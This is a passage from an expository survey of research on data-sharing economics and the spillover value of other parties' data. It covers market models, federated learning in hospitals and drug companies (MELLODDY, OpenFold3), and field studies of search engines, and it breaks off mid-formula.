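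Ownership matters in Jones and Tonetti's model because they assume that bargaining is limited. Consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one firm, and firms can't commit to leaving data they hold unused. Under the Coase theorem, parties who could bargain freely would reach the same efficient outcome whoever owned the data at the start. If drivers could sell exclusive rights, Tesla might buy them and hoard the data just as before. This commitment problem arises only because data is nonrival.

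Jones and Tonetti illustrate the model with a numerical example. The table measures welfare under each arrangement relative to the best one. A figure of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be under the best arrangement with 7.5 per cent less consumption. The sharing figures come from the 2019 working paper. Jones and Tonetti presented revised results in March 2020, with the same ranking and somewhat larger losses.

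| Who decides | Share of a firm's data sold to other firms | Welfare, 2019 | Welfare, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 1 | 1 |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| Law forbids sales | 0% | 0.396 | 0.343 |

Jones and Tonetti say that these figures are not a formal calibration to the US economy. Two of the inputs are close to guesses. One is that sharing all of a person's data harms them as much as losing 10 per cent of their consumption. The other is that a firm that sells all its data adds 20 percentage points a year to its risk of displacement. When they varied these inputs widely, consumer ownership was nearly always better than firm ownership, and where it was worse, the difference was under 1 per cent.

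The estimate of an enormous loss from a ban is less secure. It arises because the model sets no ceiling on the benefit of other firms' data. When firms can buy data, each learns from all the others, and the number of firms grows with the population, so each firm has more to learn from in a larger economy. Under a ban, each firm learns only from its own sales and loses this benefit of size. In the blood-pressure model, by contrast, unlimited data from very many other hospitals at ρ = 0.9 was worth only 900 readings to a newcomer. Jones and Tonetti assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other, and they suggest that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. They suspect that broad use would still raise productivity if the returns to data were bounded, but a 60 per cent loss probably depends on unbounded returns.

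A ban on data sales can be the best policy for some consumers. In *Privacy for Sale*, Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) compare three regimes for a shop that can sell its customers' records to a third party. In the first, the shop is free to sell records and can't credibly promise not to. In the second, the law forbids sales. In the third, promises are enforceable, so the shop can offer a private version of its product alongside a cheaper version that lets it sell the buyer's records.

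The effect of data sales on consumers depends on whether the keenest buyers also mind most about their data. Suppose a shop starts selling records and cuts its price by $2, just enough to keep its least keen customer, who loses $2 from the sale of her record. A keener customer gets the same discount, so he is $3 worse off if he loses $5 from the sale of his record, but $1.50 better off if he loses only 50 cents. The shop may also change its price to attract more or fewer customers, which can reverse these gains and losses. Dworczak and colleagues find that any of the three regimes can be best for all consumers. Enforceable promises are the safest choice, in the sense that no other regime is better for everyone, including the seller. Their model has only one consumer, so it leaves out the losses that Ann and Ben impose on each other.

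### Shared tastes and shared mistakes

*The Economics of Social Data* describes a market in which too much or too little data can be traded. An intermediary buys data from shoppers about their tastes, shares the pooled information with all shoppers, and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. Shoppers judge their own tastes with some error, so both their true tastes and their errors can be correlated across shoppers.

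Suppose a product costs nothing to make and is sold in divisible units. A shopper values the first unit at $12 or $8, with equal probability, and each further unit at a dollar less than the one before. A producer who doesn't know which kind of shopper he faces charges $5 a unit. If he knows, he charges the first kind $6 and the second $4. When the shopper knows her own taste, this information raises his average profit from $25 to $26 and lowers her average surplus, the value she gets beyond what she pays, from $14.50 to $13. An intermediary dealing with one such shopper can't profit from buying her information and selling it to the producer, because she loses $1.50 and he gains only $1. The sale would also be inefficient, since it would reduce their combined surplus by $0.50.

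Now suppose that many shoppers share the same taste and each already knows her own. Any one shopper's record reveals what all of them would pay. A shopper protects nothing by withholding hers, so she will sell it for almost nothing. The intermediary collects $1 per shopper from the producer, and every shopper loses $1.50. As with Ann and Ben, the trade happens even though it destroys value.

The opposite failure occurs when shoppers have independent tastes but share the same mistake. Suppose a craze has distorted everyone's impressions by the same unknown amount, so badly that a shopper's own impression is useless to her. On average she buys 5 units at $5 each and gets a surplus of $12.50. Pooling everyone's data reveals the size of the distortion, which each shopper can then subtract from her own impression. If everyone sells their data, she buys the right amount at a personalised price,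 her surplus rises to $13, and the producer's profit rises from $25 to $26.

But a shopper who keeps her record still learns the distortion from the others' records. She buys the right amount at the ordinary $5 price and gets $14.50. She wants $1.50 for a record that the producer values at $1, so they don't trade. The shoppers are free-riding on one another's data, and this time there is no cheap substitute for her record, because only her impression shows her own tastes.

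The intermediary can also choose how much detail to pass on. If shoppers look alike beforehand, it earns the most by selling anonymous, market-wide information, which lets the producer set a better general price but not personal prices. As the number of shoppers grows, each person's data adds less to the average, so the payment per person shrinks, and with enough shoppers the intermediary captures the full value of the information. It might add the same random error to everyone's data. This makes the data less valuable to the producer, but cheaper to buy because each record becomes a better substitute for the others.

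*The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) analyzes two extreme cases for any kind of data. Records are *perfect substitutes* if removing any one loses no information, and *perfect complements* if removing any one makes the rest worthless. For example, suppose a platform wants to know whether a product suits a buyer. The product is one of two types and the buyer prefers one of the two, with each combination equally likely. The seller's data reveals the product's type and the buyer's data reveals the preference. These data are perfect complements because neither alone gives the platform any information about the match.

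| | Data collection harms people | Data collection helps people |
|---|---|---|
| Records are perfect substitutes | Firm pays nothing, people bear the whole loss | Firm can charge nothing, people keep the whole benefit |
| Records are perfect complements | Firm compensates each person in full | Firm charges each person the full benefit |

When people's records are complements, any one person can make the whole dataset useless by withholding hers. If the use of the data harms her, this gives her bargaining power, since the firm has to compensate her for her entire loss. If it benefits her, the firm can threaten her with the loss of the whole benefit. When records are substitutes, she has no influence over the outcome. Free-riding then protects people who benefit from the data from being charged, because nobody will pay the firm to take a record it doesn't need.

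These results assume a fixed dataset. When the firm can design what to collect, Ichihashi finds that it never collects less than the efficient amount and that it leaves every consumer worse off than if it collected nothing. The firm does this by asking consumers for overlapping information. A person may therefore be right that a free service is all she receives for her data, but that price is a poor guide to what the data is worth.

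### Selling to rivals

Buyers of data can also hurt each other. Economists have designed dataset auctions that account for competition among bidders. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, consider these auctions impractical because each bidder would need to value every combination of datasets, usually before training a model on any of them. They instead study markets with fixed prices where anyone can buy, since real marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange mostly work this way.

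In the basic version of the model, a firm's purchase lowers other firms' profits by an amount that depends only on which data that firm bought. Each firm picks the datasets that give it the largest gain after paying for them, and ignores the harm to others. For example, two competing firms might each choose between two datasets. A tailored dataset brings a firm a net gain of $10 million and costs its rival $10 million in lost business. A general one brings a net gain of $9 million and harms nobody. Both firms choose the tailored dataset and end up with no net gain, when they could have had $9 million each. With *n* firms, the loss can be about as large as the total gain they could have had.

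As a remedy, Hossain and Chen propose that the marketplace charge each buyer for the harm its purchase is estimated to cause and compensate it for the harm it is estimated to suffer. The payments add up to zero. In the example, a firm that switched to the tailored dataset would gain $10 million and pay $10 million, so both firms choose the general one. The remedy depends on accurate estimates of harm, and a marketplace that charges only a fraction of the estimated harm removes only that fraction of the worst-case loss. The charge still works when buyers must learn by trial what datasets are worth to them, although learning takes time.

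Their measure of welfare counts only the buyers of data. It leaves out the sellers' revenue and, more importantly, the competing firms' customers. If a firm loses $10 million because its rival now offers a better service, some of that loss may be a gain to customers. Charging for that loss could work like an agreement among competitors to limit competition. The charge makes most sense for harms that benefit nobody.

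A seller of data also competes with its own future sales. Suppose a dataset stays useful for five years. It is worth $20,000 a year to a firm whose rival lacks it, but only $8,000 a year to each of two rivals that both have it. A seller who could commit to selling only one copy would get $100,000 for it. Without that commitment, the seller could sell the first copy and then get another $40,000 by selling a second to the rival, at no extra cost. The first buyer expects this and offers only $40,000, so the seller gets $80,000 in total from the two copies.

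*Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) models this problem as a version of the one Ronald Coase identified for durable goods, where buyers hold out because they expect the seller to cut its price later. A contract to prevent this would be hard to enforce. The seller could rename the dataset, combine some of its columns or add a little noise, and a court would have trouble deciding whether it had sold the same data twice.

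A subscription solves this problem without the seller having to promise anything. If the first firm pays by the year, signing up its rival brings in $8,000 a year but cuts the first firm's payment by $12,000. The seller would lose $4,000 a year overall, so it stops at one customer and earns the full $100,000. If the dataset cost $90,000 to build, only the subscription would make it worth building. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that subscriptions are better for consumers, even though they restore the seller's monopoly power, and that competition authorities should hesitate before attacking profits from selling data.

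They tested parts of the model on more than 3,000 products listed on Datarade, an online data marketplace. Over 80 per cent offered a subscription and 64 per cent offered a one-off purchase; many offered both. Older and better-funded sellers were more likely to use subscriptions, which fits the prediction that sellers who need cash quickly accept one-off fees. Subscriptions were also more common where the data suited more industries, and so had more potential buyers whose use could dilute its value. These are correlations, and an established company might prefer subscriptions for other reasons, such as a steadier income. The listings also don't show whether sellers held back from selling to a customer's rival.

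Sellers also have less room to charge buyers different prices when the buyers' problems are similar. *Pricing Expertise with Information Spillovers* (Hoxha, 2026) compares a stock analyst's report with a bank's opinion on whether a merger's terms are fair. Investors in one company all need the same answer, so ρ is 1. An investor with a million dollars at stake can buy the version meant for someone with a thousand, so the analyst has to charge everyone the same. An opinion on one merger reveals little about another, so banks can charge by the size of the deal. A study of US mergers that Hoxha cites found average fees of about $125,000 when the target was worth $25 million and $1 million when it was worth $1 billion. Training data that suits many buyers equally well should therefore sell at a flat price, well below what it is worth to the largest of them.

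### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Small changes to each model's assumptions can reverse its conclusion. If Ann and Ben valued their privacy at $80 instead of $120, the platform would still buy their records too cheaply, but the sale would be efficient, and the low price would affect only how the gains were divided. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms that have little fear of displacement sell more data than a social planner would choose, because they ignore their customers' privacy.

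Whether people benefit from others' data therefore depends on what the data is used for. A patient whose records help train a diagnostic model generally wants other patients' data to be informative about her, while a shopper facing personalised prices generally doesn't want other shoppers' data to be informative about her. The same record can have both effects, since a log of a user's conversations with a chatbot can improve the chatbot for everyone and also reveal things about people like that user.

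The case for consumer ownership in Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that sharing a person's data reduces only that person's privacy. Ann and Ben own their data and still sell it at a loss. Adding inferences about other people to Jones and Tonetti's model would push consumers to sell more. Because consumers in that model sell slightly too little, a weak effect could bring them closer to the planner's choice, while a strong one would make them sell too much. Neither model includes both forces, so neither shows whether consumers would sell too much or too little overall.

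The models also differ on where data comes from. Jones and Tonetti treat data as a free by-product of consumption, so an owner who can't promise exclusivity does no damage by selling to everyone, and competition among the buyers is a benefit. Liu and colleagues assume that good data takes investment, and in their model the inability to promise exclusivity drives the price down until nobody pays for quality. Jones and Tonetti's assumption fits driving records that a car collects anyway. Expert-written training examples, which someone has to commission, are closer to Liu and colleagues' model, and a rule forcing their owner to sell to all buyers could reduce the number that exist.

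## Controlled experiments: adding another party's data

Theories of free-riding and of data markets take the size of the spillover as given. Researchers measure it by training a model twice, once on one party's data alone and once with another party's data added, and testing both versions on the first party's cases. If nothing else changes between the two runs, the difference in accuracy is the spillover, which can be negative.

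### Twelve intensive-care units

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, ran this experiment with data from twelve US hospitals. Each hospital supplied records for 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The team trained more than 28,000 models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using simple weighted sums, sets of decision trees and small neural networks.

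The first experiment replaced one hospital's training data with another's, which usually made the model worse. For example, at hospital 338, a model trained on data from hospital 199 had an AUROC 0.04 lower than one trained on local data. At hospital 73, though, training on hospital 199's data raised the AUROC by 0.06 compared with local data. Hospital 73 had an unusually low death rate of 1.9 per cent, so its 1,500 training patients would have included fewer than 30 deaths, and hospital 199's records probably gave the model more deaths to learn from. The test set would have included only about eight deaths, so the 0.06 gain is uncertain.

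Adding another hospital's data to the local data also had mixed effects. Data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The drop is probably too small to distinguish from noise, because between 5 and 10 per cent of patients died at most of the hospitals, which means 20 to 40 deaths in a test set of 400.

To see whether a hospital could predict whose data would help it, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its success as a measure of the distance between them. Over all pairs of hospitals, this distance had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in accuracy from training on the other hospital's data. That change had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the data. Both correlations have the sign that theory predicts, but neither is strong. The distance accounts for only about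 9 per cent of the variation in how well a model transfers, and differences between the hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant relation to how well it transfers.

Even a weak guide was useful for choosing partners. Hospital 199 scored 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 with data from the three nearest hospitals added, and 0.826 with data from the three furthest added. A mixture drawn from all the hospitals left the score at 0.842. So a fourfold increase in training data could raise accuracy slightly, lower it slightly or leave it unchanged, depending on whose data it was. The neural network was less sensitive to the choice, and at hospital 443 even data from the three furthest hospitals improved it a little.

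The distance is only a rough stand-in for ρ, which may be one reason it predicted so little. It measures how different two hospitals' records look, whereas ρ concerns whether the same record points to the same outcome in both places. When Shen and colleagues calculated the distance without the outcomes, using only the patients' other data, the correlation hardly changed.

### The same patients in incompatible codes

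Hospital systems often store the same drug or laboratory test under different codes. An earlier paper, *UniHPF* (Hur, Oh and colleagues, 2022), showed how much of the harm from pooling can come from this alone. Its experiment used three public databases of intensive-care records, two from Beth Israel and one, eICU, that covers 208 hospitals, including the twelve Shen and colleagues used. The Beth Israel databases share no codes with eICU.

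A conventional model learns a separate representation for every code. What it learns about a Beth Israel code doesn't help with an eICU patient, whose record never contains that code, and pooling the databases only gives the model more codes to learn. In Hur and colleagues' tests, pooling generally made such models worse. They instead spelled everything out in words, so that the diagnosis code 401.9 became "unspecified essential hypertension", and had the model read the record as text. These models consistently did better with the pooled data than with one database alone.

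They also trained models on one database and then continued the training on another. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect model. The outcomes included death, length of stay and diagnosis. Three of the transfers were from the older Beth Israel database to eICU, the reverse, and from the older Beth Israel database to the newer one. Across these transfers and five of the outcomes, one conventional model did worse than with local data alone in 14 of the 15 combinations, by up to 0.034. The text model did better in 11.

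The patients and their illnesses were the same in both versions, so the change of format alone turned most of the losses into gains. In terms of the blood-pressure model, the change raised the number of effective samples per record. The gains were small, none above 0.013. Burkhart and colleagues also put all records into one shared format and found only small gains from pooling full records.

### Harm to particular groups

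Average accuracy over all patients can hide a loss for some of them. In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) studied cases where adding data from one group of people lowers accuracy for another. They call this a negative data externality on group performance. They measure negative transfer between groups rather than an unpriced effect of one party on another, because a single developer holds all the data.

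In one test, Rolf and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell from the text of a Goodreads book review whether it gave five stars. They varied the number of history and fantasy reviews in the training data, up to 400,000 in total. Adding reviews from one genre could lower accuracy on the other, but the loss was small and appeared mainly when the model already had plenty of reviews from the genre being tested. When it had fewer, reviews from the other genre helped, and in some cases a moderate number of them gave the best result. The blood-pressure model produced the same pattern.

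Larger models do not always avoid the problem, even though they have more room to learn both groups' patterns. Rolf and colleagues trained neural networks of several sizes to detect toxic online comments, and measured accuracy on comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims. Larger networks were generally more accurate overall, but some lost more accuracy than smaller ones on comments about women or Muslims when the training data also included other comments.

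The best remedy depends on the cause. If two groups have different right answers and the model can only represent one, it needs a way to treat the groups differently. If the only difference is that one group's data is noisier, the weighting that Silvestrin and colleagues used is better than splitting the data. A developer who knows which group each case belongs to can always train a separate model for the group that does worse, on whatever subset of the data works best for it, without affecting anyone else.

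Shen and colleagues also compared results across patient groups and found no consistent pattern. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but cut it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199, even though overall accuracy rose there. These large swings probably reflect very small groups. A hospital that joins a pool because its overall accuracy improves would still need to check which patients benefit.

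### Ten drug companies

In these hospital experiments, one research team held all the records. Drug companies have tried the same thing with data they keep from each other. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a project with European Union funding in which ten companies, including Novartis, Bayer, AstraZeneca and Amgen, trained a joint model.

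The task was to predict the result of a laboratory test, or *assay*, on a molecule, such as whether it blocks a particular protein. The ten companies brought about 100 million measurements on roughly 20 million compounds, from more than 40,000 assays, plus some 2 billion cruder screening results as supporting data. Far less than 1 per cent of the possible pairs of compound and assay had been measured.

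Each company's model had two parts. The first, the *trunk*, turned a description of a molecule's structure into a set of numbers, and all ten companies trained it together by federated learning. The second, the *head*, turned those numbers into predictions for the company's own assays and never left the company. This design suited companies that may study the same proteins but seldom use the same assay protocols. Through the shared trunk, a company could learn from its rivals' data how to describe molecules in general, but nothing directly about its own assays.

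Every company's joint model was better than the one it trained alone. Joint models were typically 4 per cent better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2 per cent better at estimating how active a molecule was. They could also make confident predictions for a 10 per cent wider range of molecules. The project charted each gain as a share of the gap between the company's own model and a perfect one. On that scale, a 4 per cent gain would raise a company's score from 0.60 to 0.616.

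The gains were larger for assays that measure how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, or whether the drug is toxic. This fits the theory, since every company needs this information on every candidate drug, so their tasks are presumably more alike than when each is targeting its own protein. The gains were also larger for assays on which a company was still collecting data.

Protecting confidentiality reduced accuracy, but that was a small part of the drawback. An attacker who saw one company's updates to the model could tell with over 90 per cent accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data, so the platform encrypted the updates to make only their sum visible. This also hid how much each company had contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that dividing up any money from selling the model would then be difficult, and that the Shapley value usually takes too much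 computation even without encryption. Each company received the shared trunk regardless of how much its data had improved it, which is close to the full-sharing rule under which Karimireddy and colleagues predict free-riding.

### Five drug companies and one protein model

MELLODDY showed that competitors could train models together, but the improvement was modest. In September 2026, Nature reported a much larger improvement after five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly trained OpenFold3, a model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. Apheris, a Berlin company, ran the federated learning.

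OpenFold3 predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein and another molecule form when they bind. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a good prediction helps chemists improve a drug candidate before they make it. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have determined many more such structures but keep them secret.

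The five companies trained on 20,167 of these, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, or about 4,000 from each on average. On average, each company therefore benefited from roughly four times as many structures from its rivals as from its own laboratories. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that training took close to a month on 80 processors, 16 for each company.

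For the test, the companies held back 1,056 structures from projects that were unlikely to appear in another company's training set. This was meant to prevent the model from scoring well by memorizing a rival's version of the same protein. 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, also gives the scores of Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison.

| Model | Contact area between protein and drug predicted well | Drug molecule placed within 2 ångströms |
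|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after the joint training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Two ångströms, or two ten-billionths of a metre, is about the width of an atom. The joint model placed the drug correctly in about 190 more of the 1,056 structures than the original did. It also became much better at predicting how proteins bind to each other, although nobody had trained it for that. It succeeded on 62.6 per cent of 443 such complexes, compared with around 40 per cent for public models.

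Two further comparisons show where the improvement came from. Because the joint training also used public structures newer than those behind the original model, the team trained a control version on the same public data without any private structures. Its scores were clearly lower, 网易 reports. The joint model also did better than every version that a company trained on its own private data alone, and this second comparison isolates the spillover. The rise from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent overstates the spillover, because a company that trained alone would also have gained something from its own 4,000 structures.

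For the same reason, the OpenFold3 figures are not directly comparable with MELLODDY's. MELLODDY's 4 per cent is the gain from adding nine rivals' data to a model already trained on the company's own, whereas the baseline in the OpenFold3 table includes no private data. The measures also differ. OpenFold3's is the share of structures above a threshold, and MELLODDY's is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the added data closed.

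Even so, there are good reasons to expect a larger spillover in OpenFold3. NetEase credits a better starting model, more mature engineering and improved federated learning methods. In MELLODDY, every assay was also a separate task with its own private head, whereas in OpenFold3 the five firms had nearly the same task with different proteins, because the same laws determine how a molecule fits into any protein. Each firm also had only a few thousand examples for a hard problem, so it was probably still on the steep part of the learning curve.

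The companies haven't compared their model with the newest rival systems or tested it on public benchmarks, so its lead over the best available models is uncertain. Boltz's chief executive, Gabriele Corso, found the result plausible because his company's models had improved clearly when trained on drug companies' private data.

The companies that took part own the resulting model, and academics can't use it. In effect, contributors get a more accurate model in exchange for their data. Three of the five, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, seem to have found this worthwhile, as they have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project to predict both where a molecule binds and how tightly.

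### Robots and languages

Robotics laboratories usually have far less data than hospitals or drug companies, and their robots differ from one laboratory to another. *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained one model on data from several types of robot arm. In five settings where the local dataset was small, the pooled model succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than models trained on local data. Where the local dataset was large, the same model design did no better with pooled data than with local data alone.

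Diminishing returns would produce that result, but the collaboration attributed it to the model being too small to absorb such varied data. A larger model did gain from pooling. On skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, it succeeded about three times as often as a version trained without that robot's data. So a laboratory with plenty of its own data can still benefit from others' data if they have recorded something it hasn't. Developers of general-purpose robot models have since commonly started with data pooled from many robots.

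Languages allow a more systematic test because researchers can train on any pair. In *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments and measured, for 1,444 language pairings, how much training on one language helps or hurts a model's performance in the other. The best predictor of a benefit was a shared script or language family. For instance, Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, and Malay from Indonesian. The researchers also calculated how much larger a model must be to add languages without reducing its performance in any of them. Rolf and colleagues' toxic-comment tests suggest that increasing model size alone may not be enough.

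### Similarity and the receiver's own data

The experiments support the prediction that spillovers grow with task similarity. Nearby hospitals help more than distant ones, related languages help more than unrelated ones, and drug companies gain most where they all measure the same thing. Each experiment used a substitute for ρ, such as the distance between two sets of records or membership of a language family, rather than measuring ρ itself. In the hospital study, the substitute tracked the actual benefit only loosely. The experiments are better for ranking potential partners than for estimating the value of a partner's data.

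The other prediction, that spillovers shrink as the receiver's own data grows, is harder to check because most of the experiments held that amount fixed. Shen and colleagues gave every hospital 1,500 patients, so their results can't show what would have happened with 150 or 15,000. The clearest evidence comes from Burkhart and colleagues' learning curves, in which the advantage of a model trained elsewhere disappeared as local records accumulated. Rolf and colleagues also varied the receiver's own data, and found that reviews from the other genre helped when the receiver had little data but did slight harm when it had more. The robot results also fit the prediction, with the complication about model size.

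All the companies in MELLODDY gained, even though they had been collecting data for decades. This is consistent with the prediction, because diminishing returns depend on how much data the receiver has on the question at hand. MELLODDY's data was spread over more than 40,000 assays, so a company with millions of measurements may have only a few for the assay it cares about. A large firm can have little data for most of its own tasks, which may be why even the largest drug companies find it worth joining a pool.

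### Nobody chooses how much to collect

In all of these experiments, the amount of data was fixed before training started. Researchers chose how many hospital patients or book reviews to use, and the drug companies had run their assays and determined their structures for their own purposes before anyone proposed a joint model. The experiments therefore measure the spillover but not free-riding.

That omission can matter a lot. Suppose an experimenter pooled the 900 readings that each hospital in the blood-pressure model would take without sharing. At ρ = 1, each hospital's expected squared error would fall by nearly half, from 0.1 to about 0.053 mmHg². But hospitals that expected to share would each collect half as many readings, as the game theory showed, and the error would stay at 0.1. The experiment would correctly measure the value of the data but overstate how much sharing improves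 accuracy.

Drug companies may have less scope to cut back on data collection than this suggests. A chemist who wants to improve a particular compound often needs its structure regardless of what data a rival has, so companies would collect much of the data anyway. But Oldenhof and colleagues expect better predictions to help companies decide which molecules to make and test. If a joint model lets every member skip some experiments, there will be less new data for the next round of training. That may be an efficient saving or underinvestment, and telling which would require a record of what the members collected before and after joining.

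MELLODDY's partners chose which assays to include, and only five of the nine companies in the Apheris network joined the OpenFold3 project. Companies that expected little from their rivals' data would have stayed out, so the measured gains may be larger than an average company would get. A company could also have withheld its most valuable structures and still received the full model. Eli Lilly has tied access to contribution more directly. In 2025, 网易 reports, it gave small biotechnology firms free access to 18 models trained on proprietary data worth $1 billion, on condition that they supply data in return.

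Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee higher profits. All five companies' predictions improved at once, so none gained an advantage over the other four. The gain to the group depends on whether better predictions lead to new drugs or only change which company brings the same drugs to market. Models of competition between firms differ on this question, and it can't be resolved by testing predictions on held-out structures.

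## Field studies: what other firms' data is worth in working markets

A firm gains little from a model's better score on held-out cases if customers don't notice the difference, and a firm that receives a rival's data may stop collecting its own. Researchers can observe both effects only in working markets. Most of their evidence comes from web search, where search engines record what each user types and which result they click. An engine can use these records to decide which page to put first the next time someone types the same query. Two search engines that answer the same query have a ρ close to 1, so one engine's click records should be nearly as useful to the other as its own.

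### Common searches and rare ones

Common search queries are often easy ones, such as the name of a website, so comparing them with rare queries would be a misleading way to measure the value of data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, instead kept the queries the same and changed the data. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, which in April 2020 produced results for 5,000 queries at twelve levels of data, from all of its click records down to 0.1 per cent of them, without changing its algorithm. A link with ten past clicks kept five at the 50 per cent level, one at the 10 per cent level and none below that. More than 500 people then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

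For common queries, quality rose until Cliqz was using about 20 per cent of its data and then levelled off. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used everything it had. The rare queries were the least popular 95 per cent. Cliqz's users typed each one about once a week, but together they made up 74 per cent of all searches.

The raters also scored results from Google and Bing, which did about as well as Cliqz on common queries. On rare queries, Google's results were only slightly worse than on common ones, while Cliqz's were far worse.

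The experiment shows that more data helps with rare queries, but it could not test more data than Cliqz had, so it doesn't show whether Google's data would have closed the gap. Google's algorithm may also handle rare queries better. But the experiment probably understates the effect of data within Cliqz's range, because an engine that really had a tenth of the data would also have trained its algorithm on less and had noisier click counts.

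Cliqz's browser and its Firefox extension recorded what people searched for and clicked on in any search engine, including Google. Google's results and its users' choices among them were therefore already helping to train a competitor. This weakens one of the study's checks, which found that Cliqz's top five results overlapped more with Google's as Cliqz used more data. Clicks on Google's results would push Cliqz towards Google's rankings whether or not those rankings were better.

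### What Google's data would do for Bing

A query that is rare for a small search engine may be common for a large one. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that even at Bing, 38.7 per cent of searches over a year were for queries that users had typed fewer than 100 times. To see how Bing learns, they took 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of in the previous year and followed them for the next twelve months. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

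The people who type a given query change over time. Those who search for a news story on the first day may be more eager to read about it than those who check a date a month later, so clicks can fall even as results improve. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from changes in the top result. This isolates the effect of data if, as they assume, more data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and their order.

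Allcott and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in the number of past searches for a query adds between 1.4 and 2 percentage points to its click-through rate, and that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise Bing's average rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. An earlier study, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), found gains of similar size. It also followed previously unseen queries, using logs from two major search engines. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points in its data, compared with 1.5 points on Allcott and colleagues' curve.

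Allcott and colleagues then asked whether the improvement would win Bing any users. They estimated how people choose between Google and Bing from their field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, some of whom they had paid to switch search engines. In their simulation, Google's market share is 88.9 per cent both before and after it shares its data, and the average user gains one cent a year.

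This is because the gain in quality is small and people who use Google don't see it. Users who do see Bing's quality may not respond much to it either. For some of the people paid to try Bing, the researchers' browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, and the margin of error includes both no effect and a fall of 9 points. Even in a simulation where everyone pays attention and knows how good both search engines are, data sharing takes only another 0.1 points from Google's share.

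Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the learning curve from new queries and extended it to popular ones. Their participants were paid online survey takers using desktop computers, not phones. The simulation also holds both companies' investment fixed, but Klein and colleagues expect the main benefit of sharing to come from investment. They argue that a small search engine with enough data would have a better chance of winning customers and so more reason to improve, which would put pressure on Google. Neither study tests that argument. Microsoft supplied the Bing data for the Allcott study, three of its five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

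### Losing a market leader's help

Small search companies often use a larger one's output instead of its raw data. For example, DuckDuckGo gets search suggestions, the completions that appear as a user types, from Bing. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) studied a Chinese technology company that mixed its own suggestions with those of the country's leading search engine. The company randomly divided 2.3 million users into two groups and, for 108 days, showed one group only its own suggestions.

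That group clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often. A 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions led to a 1.85 per cent fall in clicks on the top search result, so losing the leader's suggestions would reduce clicks on the top result by a little under 1 per cent.

The loss fell from between 8.1 and 9 per cent in the first three weeks to between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent in the last few weeks. It was smaller for queries on which the company had accumulated more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on the leader had slowed the company's accumulation of its own data, and that its own suggestions improved once the leader's were gone. They found that several other explanations, such as users getting used to the change, did not account for the pattern, but they still describe the evidence for their explanation as suggestive.

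This is the closest these field studies come to observing the free-riding that game theory predicts, though the company may not have chosen to collect less data. Slower accumulation could be a side effect of using someone else's suggestions. A short experiment would have overstated the value of the leader's help by a factor of about two, because it would have missed what the company could learn alone. About half of the initial loss remained after 16 weeks, and the study ended too soon to show whether the rest would have disappeared.

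Lei and colleagues propose that companies in this position keep the leader's suggestions but rank them lower, as the company did in a second experiment. This may preserve much of the benefit while the companies build up their own data.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

All of these studies find diminishing returns to data, and sceptics conclude that a data advantage can't protect a large firm for long. They often cite Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues' 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts. The forecasts for a product became more accurate as Amazon observed it for longer, but each extra week helped less. Observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

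Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, makes the sceptical argument with a formula. A firm predicts something about each customer, such as how much they will spend, from a measurement that explains a share *S* of the variation between customers. It has to learn how the measurement relates to spending from *n* past records. The resulting reduction in its squared error is approximately

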